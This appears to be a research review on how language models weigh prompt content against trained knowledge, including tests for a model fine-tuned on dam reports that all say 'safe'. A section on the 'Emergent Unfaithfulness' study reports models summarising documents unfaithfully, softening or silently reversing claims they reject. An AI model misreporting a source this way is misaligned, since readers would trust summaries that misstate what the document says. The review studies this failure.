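Li, Chen and Tong, in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that some of the most influential attention heads help a model use both the prompt and its memory at once. A few heads can still strongly affect how often a model follows the prompt. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, silenced the five heads that most favoured the prompt in each of three small models without instruction tuning. The models then followed the prompt 31 to 83 percentage points less often. Silencing five random heads from similar layers made almost no difference, and silencing the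 five that most favoured memory made the models follow the prompt only 8 to 20 points more often.

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* that moving a model's activations along a single direction in the residual stream can shift it between the prompt's answer and the stored one. A direction learned from simple facts also worked on tasks with retrieved documents and rules, which suggests that models have a general tendency to favor one source or the other. Fine-tuning on the dam reports could shift that tendency as well as teaching the verdict. A tester can check by giving the model a prompt that contradicts what it learned in training about something unrelated, such as a railway timetable. If the fine-tuned model also fails to use a new timetable that the starting model would have used, the fine-tuning has affected more than its answers about the dam.

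### A document, an earlier answer and an instruction

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that researchers got contradictory results because they studied different situations. In a 2021 experiment, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages, and models kept their trained answer about 47 per cent of the time. In a 2024 experiment by Xie and colleagues, models followed fluent false passages about 96 per cent of the time. Swapping a name can make a passage incoherent, which may be why models followed the altered passages less often.

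The framework has three cases. When a model sees one document and a question, the quality of the document should matter most. When the model has already given its own answer, the strength of its stored knowledge should matter most. When the prompt specifies which source to use, that instruction should determine which source the model relies on.

Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works, and sorted the questions from obscure to famous by their subjects' Wikipedia page views. The contrary document was a single false sentence. In the second situation, the model's answer appeared in its own turn of the conversation, followed by a statement that a new source disagreed. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer. The last column comes from a separate test with 100 questions.

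| Model | Famous facts, document alone | Famous facts, after own answer | Obscure facts, after own answer | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 71.7% | 95.3% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 71.0% | 94.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 94.5% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 43.4% | 64.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 53.8% | 84.6% | 50.6% |

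When instructed to use only the document, all five models adopted the false answer essentially every time. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence less often when its earlier answer appeared in its own turn (84.0 per cent) than when the user's message reminded it of that answer (98.2 per cent).

These figures overstate how easily a false sentence overrode what the models had learned in training. Without any document, the models answered only 40 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly, so the false sentence often replaced a wrong answer or a guess. The experiment also did not vary the document's quality, so the explanation of the 47 and 96 per cent figures is based on comparing two older studies.

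Researchers disagree about which learned facts are hardest to override with a prompt. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that changeable facts are harder to override, and that changeability predicts this difficulty better than popularity does. Jeripity Venkata found that popularity had an effect but changeability, measured by edits to the database Wikidata, did not. Most of the facts in that test were stable, which may explain the difference.

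Neither measure fits the dam well. The condition of a wall can change, but the corpus repeats only one verdict on it, and in that respect the verdict is more like a famous, settled fact. *When to Trust Context* (2025) found that models quickly stopped following false context about facts they knew well as the context became less plausible. For facts they knew poorly, they agreed with the context more than 70 per cent of the time, even when it was extremely far off. We might therefore expect the starting model to accept almost any report about this dam, and the fine-tuned model to be more selective.

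The dam reports never disagree about the verdict, which could matter for another reason. In controlled training experiments, *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (2025) found that models learned to make good use of both their training and the prompt only when the training documents repeated information, contained a moderate amount of internal inconsistency, and mentioned some facts much more often than others. But the starting model may already have learned to balance the two sources in pretraining, and narrow fine-tuning need not undo that.

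### One sentence or a whole passage

Pandere's team compared three models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and good responses. They presented each false fact in two ways. The terse version was one sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball." The coherent version was a passage that supported the claim with invented details, such as Messi's career in the NBA. The table shows the share of prompts on which each model followed the false claim.

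| Model family | One sentence, before tuning | One sentence, after tuning | Passage, before tuning | Passage, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.65 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.87 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Tuning made all three models much more likely to reject the single sentence, but they still followed the passage at least 88 per cent of the time. Tuning worked mostly by changing how strongly existing attention heads contributed. The most important heads before and after tuning overlapped by 60 to 82 per cent, and both sets were in the upper half of the network.

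A model's sensible tendency to reject unsupported falsehoods could also lead it to reject short true statements. An engineer who types "the wall is cracked" might get a different answer from one who pastes the full report, even if both engineers are equally reliable.

It is hard to tell which feature of the passage made the models favour the false answer, because the passage offered support for that answer, repeated it three to five times and was also longer. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) helps separate length from content. Across 31 models, a coherent passage of about 120 tokens always raised the probability of the prompt's answer, by a median of 0.19. The paper also tests the effect of putting unrelated prose about plant cells between the false claim and the question. Adding 128 tokens of this prose raised the rate at which Pythia 2.8B followed the claim from 29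 to 93 per cent. In many newer models it lowered the rate, by up to 28 points in the Qwen3 family and 39 in Ministral 3. Length alone therefore can't explain why coherent passages work on every model, but repetition might.

Fouilhé's team also found that the effect of tuning depends on the model family. Further training after pretraining made Qwen3 models give the memorised answer 12.7 points less often on average, but made the Instruct versions of Ministral 3 give it 20.9 points more often. Tuning therefore does not always cause the shift towards memory that Pandere and colleagues found.

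Differences in setup may explain why Pandere's tuned models rejected most single sentences when four of Jeripity Venkata's five accepted nearly all of them. Pandere's models were much smaller, and they had to complete a sentence without the chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking in a conversation. About 60 to 70 per cent of the prompts concerned athletes and their sports. In Qwen3-14B, a change in wording alone, from a plain question to a sentence beginning "Of course", moved the rate of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points.

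### How instruction tuning could weaken the prompt

Earlier work had already suggested that instruction tuning can make a model less likely to follow its prompt. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tested models repeatedly during instruction tuning, using prompts that contradicted what the models had learned. The rate at which Llama 2 7B followed the prompt rose from about 30 to 60 per cent, then fell to around 35 per cent, while its scores on standard tests kept improving. The peak often came well before the end of the first epoch, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely cause.

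The researchers looked for simpler explanations for the decline. They removed training examples that named countries or capitals and tested the model on capitals, but the decline remained, as it did when they kept only examples that came with a passage to read. But it nearly disappeared when they removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could best predict without the passage.

This result points to the proposed mechanism. In some examples, the model can learn a fact only from the passage, such as that Emmy, an invented person, loved playing the violin. In others, the passage is redundant because the model already knows the fact, such as that Einstein played the violin.

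The slope of the loss, 1 − p, shows how the balance could shift. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.1 for the right answer about Emmy and 0.7 for the one about Einstein. The slopes are 0.9 and 0.3, so Emmy's example has more influence and trains the model to use the passage. Once it does, the probabilities might rise to 0.98 and 0.90, with slopes of 0.02 and 0.10. Einstein's example then has more influence, and the model can improve on it by relying more on facts stored in its weights. Goyal and colleagues proved that attention moves towards the passage and then back in a simplified one-layer network. They found a similar pattern in Llama 2, but don't claim that it caused the change in the model's answers.

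Fine-tuning on a narrow corpus could be an extreme case of the same process. Once the model has learned to predict "safe" every time, each description of the wall is as redundant as the Einstein passage. Goyal's team did not test this case, but if the mechanism applies, extra epochs would also make the model use its prompt less. A tester could save copies of the model throughout fine-tuning and give each one the graded series of inspection reports. If the reports' effect on the model's answers grew and then shrank over fine-tuning, that would support this explanation.

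The 2026 results support only part of the account. Pandere's finding that tuning changes the strength of existing heads fits well with a shift of attention. But that study compared models only before and after tuning, so it could not have detected a rise followed by a fall. The Qwen3 results show that post-training can make a model rely more on its prompt. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) also found that fine-tuning Qwen3 models with more context helped when the test-time context was right, but generally hurt when it was wrong.

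Coherent passages may not always protect against the decline either. Goyal's team saw the decline with fluent passages about fictional events, in which they deliberately varied the answer's position. Pandere's passages repeated the answer, which made it much easier to find.

The chat template may also be part of the cause. In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that tuned models became worse at using information from the user when the template was applied. In an earlier version, they report that few training instructions depend on text from the user, and suggest that models therefore learn to give the user's words less weight. Testers should use the same template as the firm, because a test without it could miss this effect.

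### Reporting a document and judging what is true

Whether a model should follow the prompt depends on the task. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first established what each model believed about a set of contested questions, then gave it passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. One implausible passage attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party.

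When the models only had to copy a sentence, it made little difference whether the passage contradicted their beliefs. When they had to answer from the passage alone, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its belief. When they had to answer from their own knowledge, the passage still influenced their answers. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2 per cent with an agreeing passage, 33.7 per cent with a plausible contradiction and 71.8 per cent with an implausible one.

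GPT-5.5 did far better in Jeripity Venkata's similar test, adopting the false answer only 6.1 per cent of the time. It is a later model, but it also had an easier task, because its prompt contained only one unsupported sentence and warned that the document might contain errors. GPT-5.2 read a whole passage about a question with more than one acceptable answer.

Knowledge conflicts can also affect the language model that grades the answers. Sun, Bai and Dredze found that, on 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than the humans agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.79 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). In one case, GPT-4o marked a response wrong for repeating dangerous dental advice from the passage, although the response gave the required answer. A grading model with prior knowledge about cracked dams could make similar mistakes, so a person should check a sample of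 its labels.

A model can also misreport a document without telling the reader. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in their main claim, which models generally accept in one version and reject in the other. The researchers asked 22 models, including several saved at different stages of training, to summarise both versions. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, even if the model disagreed with it in a separate note.

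Every model was less faithful to the claims it rejected, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Some summaries changed "confirmed" to "claims", and others stated the opposite of the document with no warning. The gap also includes refusals, which readers can see. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but on documents about safety topics it refused 46.6 per cent of the time and reversed the claim only 1.3 per cent of the time. Tulu 3 70B reversed 6.2 per cent of such claims before direct preference optimisation, a training stage that uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and one version reversed 46.9 per cent after it.

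Asking models to reason before summarising did not solve the problem, and in Llama 3.1 70B it widened the gap from 26.1 to 40.7 points. How the models failed depended heavily on the kind of document. With 328 real posts containing health misinformation, models were still unfaithful 37 to 46 per cent of the time when asked directly, but they mostly softened the claims, and they reversed a claim in only 2 of 4,592 responses.

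The gap was close to zero for contested political and historical claims, where the models had no confident belief. This suggests another test of the dam model, which is to ask it to summarise two reports that are identical except that one finds the wall sound and the other finds it failing. If it summarises the first accurately but softens the second, and the starting model summarises both accurately, fine-tuning has affected how the model reports evidence as well as how it judges the dam.

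### Why a model can withstand debate and still follow a document

The models that Slocum and colleagues trained on synthetic documents mostly stuck to their false statements through four turns of debate, but in many knowledge-conflict experiments, models abandoned a well-known fact after a single sentence that contradicted it. These results are easier to reconcile given what the models were asked to do in each experiment.

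When a passage comes directly before a question, a model may reasonably take the question to mean "What does this passage say?" It can then give the passage's answer without changing how it would answer elsewhere. Jeripity Venkata's results fit this reading, since telling Claude to use its own knowledge cut its rate of false answers from 100 to 7.6 per cent, even though the same sentence was still in the prompt. A debate is about what is true, so the model has more reason to rely on what it learned in training.

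The evidence also differed, because the opponent in the Kansas debate didn't name a specific alternative. Jeripity Venkata's false sentences did, although they offered no support for it, and so did the web page that changed the answers of Slocum's models. In addition, a debate keeps the model's earlier answers in the prompt, and in Jeripity Venkata's experiment this alone made GPT-5.5 and Claude much less likely to give up famous facts.

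If the dam model answers "unsafe" after reading the inspection report, the engineer should therefore check whether it would also advise lowering the reservoir.

### Choices for the tester

The tester should first vary the task, using the same report in separate conversations. In one, the tester asks for a summary; in another, whether the wall is sound according to the report alone; and in a third, whether the dam is safe, all things considered. If the summary leaves out the cracks, the model has failed before it has to weigh any evidence. If the model summarises the cracks accurately and says that the wall is unsound according to the report, but that the dam is safe all things considered, it can use the findings and is giving its training more weight. Whether that is justified depends on how strong the findings are.

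The wording of the report can affect the model's answers, as can the wording of the questions. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) found that models were more likely to keep a wrong answer if the new document mentioned it. Giving the models eight worked examples did not remove this bias. Real inspection reports often summarise earlier findings, so the tester should compare a version that says "previous inspections found the dam safe" with one that leaves it out.

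To test the effect of the source, the tester can put the same measurements in a formal inspection report and in a hurried email from the site. The report may deserve more trust, but the measurements should affect the model's answer in both cases. If only the report changes the answer, the tester should check whether a formal report with no measurements would change it too.

Length is the easiest of these to get wrong, because adding evidence usually makes a text longer. Sun, Bai and Dredze controlled for length by repeating a passage until it was as long as a version with an explanation. Repetition increased the models' reliance on the passage at least as much as the explanation did. The tester can do the same with a one-line finding of cracks, comparing it with versions that add unrelated text, repeat the finding, or add crack widths and seepage rates. If the repeated finding changes the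 verdict as much as the measurements do, the model is probably responding to how often the text mentions the cracks rather than to how serious they are.

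## Telling overfitting and mode collapse from a held view

If the dam model answers "safe" whichever inspection report the engineer pastes in, it may be overfitted, it may have undergone mode collapse, or it may hold its view firmly enough that one report doesn't change the verdict. Overfitting and mode collapse refer to different measurements, and getting the same answer each time establishes neither. A tester can usually separate the three explanations by sampling many answers and sorting them by what they conclude.

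### Two different measurements

To check for overfitting, the tester sets aside some texts before fine-tuning, say 200 of the 2,000 dam reports, and trains the model on the other 1,800. The loss on both sets usually falls at first. If it keeps falling on the training reports but rises on the held-out reports, the model is overfitting.

This check can miss the most important problem here, which is a model that writes "safe" regardless of the wall's condition. The held-out reports also conclude "safe", so such a model will predict their verdicts almost perfectly. Its total held-out loss might rise because it has memorised inspectors' names and dates, even as its loss on the verdict keeps falling. The tester therefore needs a second held-out set of reports on other dams with mixed verdicts, and should record the loss on the verdict separately.

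Mode collapse concerns the spread of a model's answers, and a spread can only be too narrow in comparison with something else. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, make the comparison explicit. They start from the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide:

C = Σ p²

where the sum runs over the possible answers. They then divide the model's collision probability by that of a target, the distribution that the answers ought to have:

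R = C(model) / C(target)

A ratio above 1 means mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means that the answers vary too much.

Suppose the dam model answers "safe" with probability 0.98, so its C is 0.98² + 0.02², or about 0.96. If the target is a group of engineers, 70 per cent of whom would call the dam safe, the target's C is 0.58 and R is 1.66, so the model has collapsed. If the target is the corpus, where every report says "safe", the target's C is 1 and R is 0.96, so the model's answers vary slightly too much.

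Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the two collision probabilities can differ by at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target to the model, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts another. For a unanimous corpus, this divergence is the loss on the verdict, so repeated answers have to agree as that loss approaches zero. Successful training on the dam reports should therefore make samples agree, and their agreement isn't a sign of a fault. Fine-tuning had the opposite effect when the target answers were diverse. On survey questions, three of the four models they tested began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and all four came close to 1 after enough fine-tuning on people's responses.

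*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) measures two kinds of diversity separately. Per-input diversity is the variety among many answers to one prompt, and across-input diversity is the variety among single answers to many prompts. If a model fine-tuned on texts about one dam answers "safe" 98 times in 100 to the same prompt, it has low per-input diversity, but that answer may be right. If it also answers "safe" about a hairline crack, an open breach and a different dam, its verdicts have low across-input diversity too. Of the two kinds of collapse, only the second would explain why contrary evidence has no effect.

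The same experiments show a model losing variety without overfitting. Kirk's team compared a model trained on example summaries with one that also went through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model for the kinds of answers people prefer. The RLHF model wrote better summaries of Reddit posts, which it had trained on, and of news articles, which it had not. But its 16 summaries of any one post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the other model's. Variety across summaries of different posts fell less, and a measure of how often the summaries contradicted each other did not change meaningfully.

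Model collapse is different from mode collapse, despite the similar name. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines it as the decline in performance when developers train successive generations of models on more and more machine-generated data. Other papers use the term differently. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) compares the definitions in 28 prominent papers, and one of them, the disappearance of some kinds of real data from a model's output, overlaps with mode collapse. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* uses the term in its title to mean a loss of output diversity. A firm that has a language model write its 2,000 reports and then fine-tunes once has trained only one generation on machine-generated data. If its model gave the same verdict for every dam, the single conclusion shared by the reports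 would explain that better than a decline over successive generations.

### Overfitting with varied wording

A model can overfit severely and still produce varied text. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several language models on 2,000 passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long, for 20 epochs, until the training loss was almost zero. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and the type-token ratio is the number of different tokens in a text divided by the total.

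| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on new texts | 13.1 | 103 |
| Entropy of next-token predictions | 3.47 | 1.46 |
| Average probability of the likeliest token | 48.4% | 74.4% |
| Type-token ratio | 34.5% | 62.6% |
| Texts that people rated at least as good as the original | 25.6% | 42.9% |

By the usual definition, the model was badly overfitted, since its average loss on new texts rose from about 2.6 to 4.6. Yet with greedy decoding it repeated itself much less, and people liked its writing more. The hyperfitted models also rarely copied their training data, with fewer than 2 per cent of their texts sharing a run of more than ten tokens with it. When Carlsson's team used a filter to stop the models from continuing any five-token sequence found in the training data, the quality of the texts hardly changed.

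The confidence also extended to subjects outside the training data. After the word "Manchester", the hyperfitted model gave "United" a probability of 92.8 per cent, although neither word appeared in the fiction. The next word in the input text was "City".

When Carlsson and colleagues trained a model on the same passages in a different order, its top choice for the next token changed at about 30 per cent of positions. Someone who has trained only one model on the dam reports therefore can't tell how much of its behaviour comes from the reports and how much from their order. Training another copy on the same reports in shuffled order, then giving it the same contrary evidence, would help separate the two.

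Hyperfitting and lowering the temperature both reduce the entropy of a model's predictions, but they are not equivalent. *Beyond Temperature* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. Lowering the original model's temperature to about 0.59 gave its predictions the same average entropy as the hyperfitted model's, but its type-token ratio stayed at 0.397, compared with 0.684 for the hyperfitted model.

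That comparison is weaker than it looks, because temperature never changes which token is most likely, so a model that always picks the most likely token will write nearly the same text at any temperature. The token rankings are better evidence. The hyperfitted model's top choice differed from the original's in 43 per cent of steps, and in a separate sample about 13 per cent of its choices had ranked below tenth in the original. The change also depended on context, since adding a fixed boost to the 500 most promoted tokens did not reproduce it.

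Both studies measured how models write, not what they conclude, but they show that low entropy, high held-out loss and fresh wording can occur together. A hyperfitted dam model could therefore explain its verdict in new sentences every time, and this variety would not be evidence of fresh thought.

### Counting conclusions

Post-trained models often vary their wording more but their meaning less. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, an open model family, through its stages of training. On a story-writing task, a measure of variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the version trained to reason, while a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. On easy mathematics problems, 16 answers from a fully trained model were equivalent to only about 1.3 distinct answers.

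Measures of meaning can mislead too. Most convert each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compute how similar the embeddings are. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 25 models, using 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82.

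Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers should be compared with a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated prompts as their baseline, and such answers have little in common. Schaeffer's team instead paired answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained.

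The problem is worse for verdicts, because opposite verdicts can share a subject and most of their words. An embedding may well rate "the wall is sound and the dam is safe" and "the wall is unsound and the dam is unsafe" as near-duplicates. Karouzos's team found a hint of this on questions about values. The reasoning model's answers had become much more alike by the embedding measure, but a classifier that looks for contradictions still found more contradictions than agreements among them.

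Schaeffer and colleagues therefore also had a language model label the content of each answer. Of 750 metaphors for time, 80.5 per cent used a river, and the rest used many rarer images. They summarised this spread as an effective number of ideas, which is the exponential of the entropy (in natural logarithms) of the labels' shares. For the dam, each answer's label would be its verdict, so 98 "safe" answers and 2 "unsafe" ones would give an effective number of verdicts of about 1.1, however varied the wording.

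Even a perfect count has to be compared with human writing. People have long compared time to a river, so the 80.5 per cent might reflect how people write. Schaeffer's team could not settle this, because they suspected that language models had written most of the responses they collected from people.

### How the starting model may already have collapsed

Preference training is one cause of lost variety in a model's answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (*Verbalized Sampling*, 2025) trace this loss partly to what they call typicality bias: people who rate answers tend to favour familiar text.

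RLHF can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong bias in the model. A common form of it maximises reward while penalising the model for moving away from where it started. At the optimum, if one answer earns Δ more reward than another, training multiplies the odds in its favour by exp(βΔ), where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose raters slightly prefer reassuring answers, so that those answers earn 0.1 more reward, and β is 30. Even odds between a reassuring answer and a worrying one then become about 20 to 1. A starting model trained this way would lean towards "safe" before it had read any dam reports.

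Training on examples can have the same effect when the examples come from few sources. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 first trained on about 2.3 million worked answers from only two other models, and its answers lost 62 per cent of their variety in meaning on average over 15 tasks. Another version started from that model and trained on examples from a broader mix of sources, and it had lost 38 per cent by the end of the same stage. A version that skipped both examples and preference training kept 93 per cent of its variety. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped the reasoning model from writing out its reasoning, its answers did not become more varied, so the narrowing came from the model's weights rather than the format of its answers.

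A model can retain an alternative answer that it rarely produces. As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which means asking the model for several answers with a probability for each. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this did about as well as asking for all the answers. Either request is easy to try on the dam. If a model always answers "safe" but lists "unsafe" with a probability of 0.2 when asked for every reasonable assessment, sampling alone has missed an alternative that the model can still give.

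### When training removes access to the alternative

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, come closest to testing how fine-tuning on texts that all reach one conclusion affects a model's ability to reach the opposite one. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposing cultural values, such as individual choice and loyalty to a group. They fine-tuned models to choose the same side every time, then used new questions to measure each model's default, which is the side it chooses without guidance, and its steerability, which is how well it can choose either side when the prompt describes that side and tells the model to follow it.

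After fine-tuning on examples, the models' default choice changed almost completely within a small fraction of the first epoch. Steerability declined more gradually, and as it failed, the models chose the trained side even when the prompt requested the other. Both effects appeared in areas of life that the training questions never covered. Steerability lasted longer in free-form answers, and some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it.

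The researchers then tested whether steering failed because the model could identify the requested answer but not give it, or because it could no longer tell which answer fit the request. They described one side and asked the model which of the two answers expressed it. Recognition failed on most of the questions where steering had failed. They then took versions of Llama 3.1 that scored near zero on both tests and briefly trained them on recognition questions alone. Both scores rose above 90 per cent on new questions, while the models mostly kept their trained default. The steering and recognition prompts were worded similarly, which may account for part of the recovery.

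These questions have no correct answer, and an instruction is not evidence, so the results may not carry over fully to the dam, but they suggest a check. The tester describes an inspector who thinks the wall is failing, shows the model two short assessments, and asks which one that inspector wrote. If the fine-tuned model picks the reassuring assessment and the starting model doesn't, the fine-tuned model is unlikely to be weighing the alternatives when it keeps answering "safe", because it can no longer reliably tell them apart. If it picks correctly and still answers "safe", it may hold a view.

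Dierking and colleagues also found that the default shifted long before steerability disappeared. Extra epochs on the dam reports could therefore do harm that a count of "safe" answers would not show, because that count would already be close to 100.

### The two-condition sampling test

The basic test compares a model's verdicts after favourable and contrary evidence.

1. Write two inspection reports of the same length and layout, one describing a sound wall and one describing serious cracks. Leave the verdict out of both.
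2. Sample 100 answers from the fine-tuned model with each report, using a new conversation for every answer and an ordinary temperature.
3. Label each answer "safe", "unsafe" or undecided, ignoring how it is worded.
4. Repeat all of this with the starting model, which makes 400 answers in total.

Suppose the fine-tuned model answers "safe" 98 times out of 100 with the favourable report and 97 times out of 100 with the contrary one. The difference is one percentage point, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −3 to 5 points. The reported cracks had little or no effect on the model's verdict.

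If the starting model's counts are 90 and 88, the report was probably too weak, or such findings already had little effect on the starting model. If they are 90 and 30, fine-tuning has made the verdict much less responsive. The cracks may still have changed the fine-tuned model's probability without changing its verdict, because a model that always reports the likelier verdict gives the same answer at a probability of 0.71 as at 0.98. The tester should therefore also ask for a probability and repeat the test with the graded series of reports.

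Suppose the counts are 98 and 40. The difference is 58 points, with an interval from about 48 to 68, so the reports clearly affected the verdict, and neither recitation nor collapse can fully explain the counts. Comparing them with the starting model's 90 and 30 helps show what fine-tuning did, if we treat the share of "safe" answers as the model's probability. The table gives the counts that three simple changes would produce.

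| Effect of fine-tuning | "Safe" after favourable report | "Safe" after contrary report |
|---|---|---|
| Sharper predictions only, like a lower temperature | 98 | 18 |
| Higher starting odds, with evidence counting as before | 98 | 70 |
| Verdict no longer depends on the report | 98 | 98 |

The first row comes from multiplying the starting model's log odds by the factor that raises a probability of 0.90 to 0.98. This sharpening makes "safe" even rarer after the cracks, because the starting model already favoured "unsafe" in that condition. The middle row comes from adding the same amount to the log odds in both conditions. A model should behave this way if the 2,000 reports gave it good reason to expect a sound wall but no reason to discount cracks.

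A count of 40 lies between these two patterns, so fine-tuning seems to have both raised the odds of "safe" and sharpened the predictions. The estimate is rough, because a small change in a rate near 100 per cent changes the odds a lot. If the true rate after the favourable report were 96 rather than 98, the odds would be about half as large. A favourable report that leaves some doubt would be better, because it would keep both counts away from 100.

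### What each explanation leaves unexplained

A result of 98 and 97 is compatible with recitation, collapse or a strongly held view, but these explanations predict different results on other tests.

| Observation | Recitation | Collapse onto "safe" | Held view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers copy long passages from the reports | Expected | Not expected | Not expected |
| The model also calls a visibly breached dam elsewhere safe | Possible | Expected | Not expected |
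| The model sets aside little for a breach here, but more for riskier dams | Not expected | Not expected | Expected |
| Its stated probability falls as the findings get worse | Not expected | Not expected | Expected |

Recitation does not easily explain answers in new wording. The tester can measure the longest run of tokens that each answer shares with the reports, then add a filter, like the one Carlsson's team used, that stops the model from continuing sentences from its training texts. If the verdict is still "safe" with the filter on, it does not depend on copying those texts. Recitation also does not explain success on downstream tasks such as writing an evacuation plan, since no dam report contains one.

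Collapse can explain new wording and some downstream success. A model that has become optimistic about every structure will also write a small emergency budget for this dam. Collapse can't easily explain why the same model would write a large budget for a dam with a poor record, so downstream tasks need a comparison case, preferably one for which the starting model gives a cautious answer.

If the model's probability stays the same whatever the findings, a held view can't be the explanation. A held view is also a poor explanation if the model defends the verdict when asked directly but plans as if the wall were weak.

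The explanation may also vary with the prompt. The dam model could recite its training texts when a question resembles the opening of a report, but use the conclusion sensibly when working on a budget, so the tester should record which prompts produce which behaviour.

### One hundred answers and one witness

When 98 answers out of 100 agree, it is tempting to count them as 98 votes for the safety of the dam. Survey statisticians have a correction for this kind of mistake, because members of one household tend to answer alike. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply it to repeated answers from a language model. If n answers have a correlation of ρ in whether they are correct, they are worth

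n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.9, 100 answers are worth 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.9), or about 1.1. More sampling barely helps, because the value can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 1.1.

The formula comes from the variance of the number of correct answers. If each answer is correct with probability s, its variance is s(1 − s). The variance for n answers is the sum of n of these variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each covariance equal to ρs(1 − s). This sum is ns(1 − s)[1 + (n − 1)ρ], so correlation multiplies the variance by the factor in square brackets.

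The software draws each answer separately, so answers to one fixed prompt are independent, and Bay and Yearick report a dependence close to zero among repeated answers to a single problem. Answers are correlated across many prompts because they share errors. For example, a model tested on many dams might answer correctly 98 per cent of the time for 80 per cent of the dams, and 2 per cent of the time for the rest. Across this collection, the correlation between answers about the same dam is about 0.88, because when the model is wrong about a dam, nearly all its answers about that dam are wrong.

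The 100 samples therefore count as 100 observations of how often the model answers "safe" to this prompt, so the confidence intervals in the two-condition test are valid. But they amount to roughly one piece of evidence about whether the wall is safe. If each answer were independent evidence that doubled the odds of its own verdict, 98 "safe" answers against 2 would multiply the odds of safety by 2⁹⁶, a 29-digit number, whereas one such piece of evidence would only double them.

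A majority vote makes this worse because it hides the model's uncertainty. If the model gives "safe" a probability of 0.6, the majority of 100 samples will be "safe" about 97 per cent of the time. When the model's most common answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

To estimate the correlation, the tester needs dams whose true condition someone has checked. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) warns against pooling the two classes, here safe and unsafe dams, when counting verdicts. An accurate model answers "safe" for nearly all safe dams and "unsafe" for nearly all unsafe ones, so in a pooled sample its answers about each dam look strongly correlated because they are right. Computing the correlation separately for safe and unsafe dams avoids this.

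Consulting other models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the same formula to nine models from seven families that judged the same items. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about two independent judges. By the formula, that corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.44. Nine models that the firm had fine-tuned on the same 2,000 dam reports would probably share even more errors.

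## Confidence that does not track correctness

The dam model may answer "safe" in nearly every sample because it gives that verdict a probability of 0.98. The engineer can't infer from this how often the model is right when it is that confident. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 98 per cent of the answers it gives with 98 per cent confidence are correct.

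### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester collects many answers that someone can check, sorts them into bins by confidence, and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

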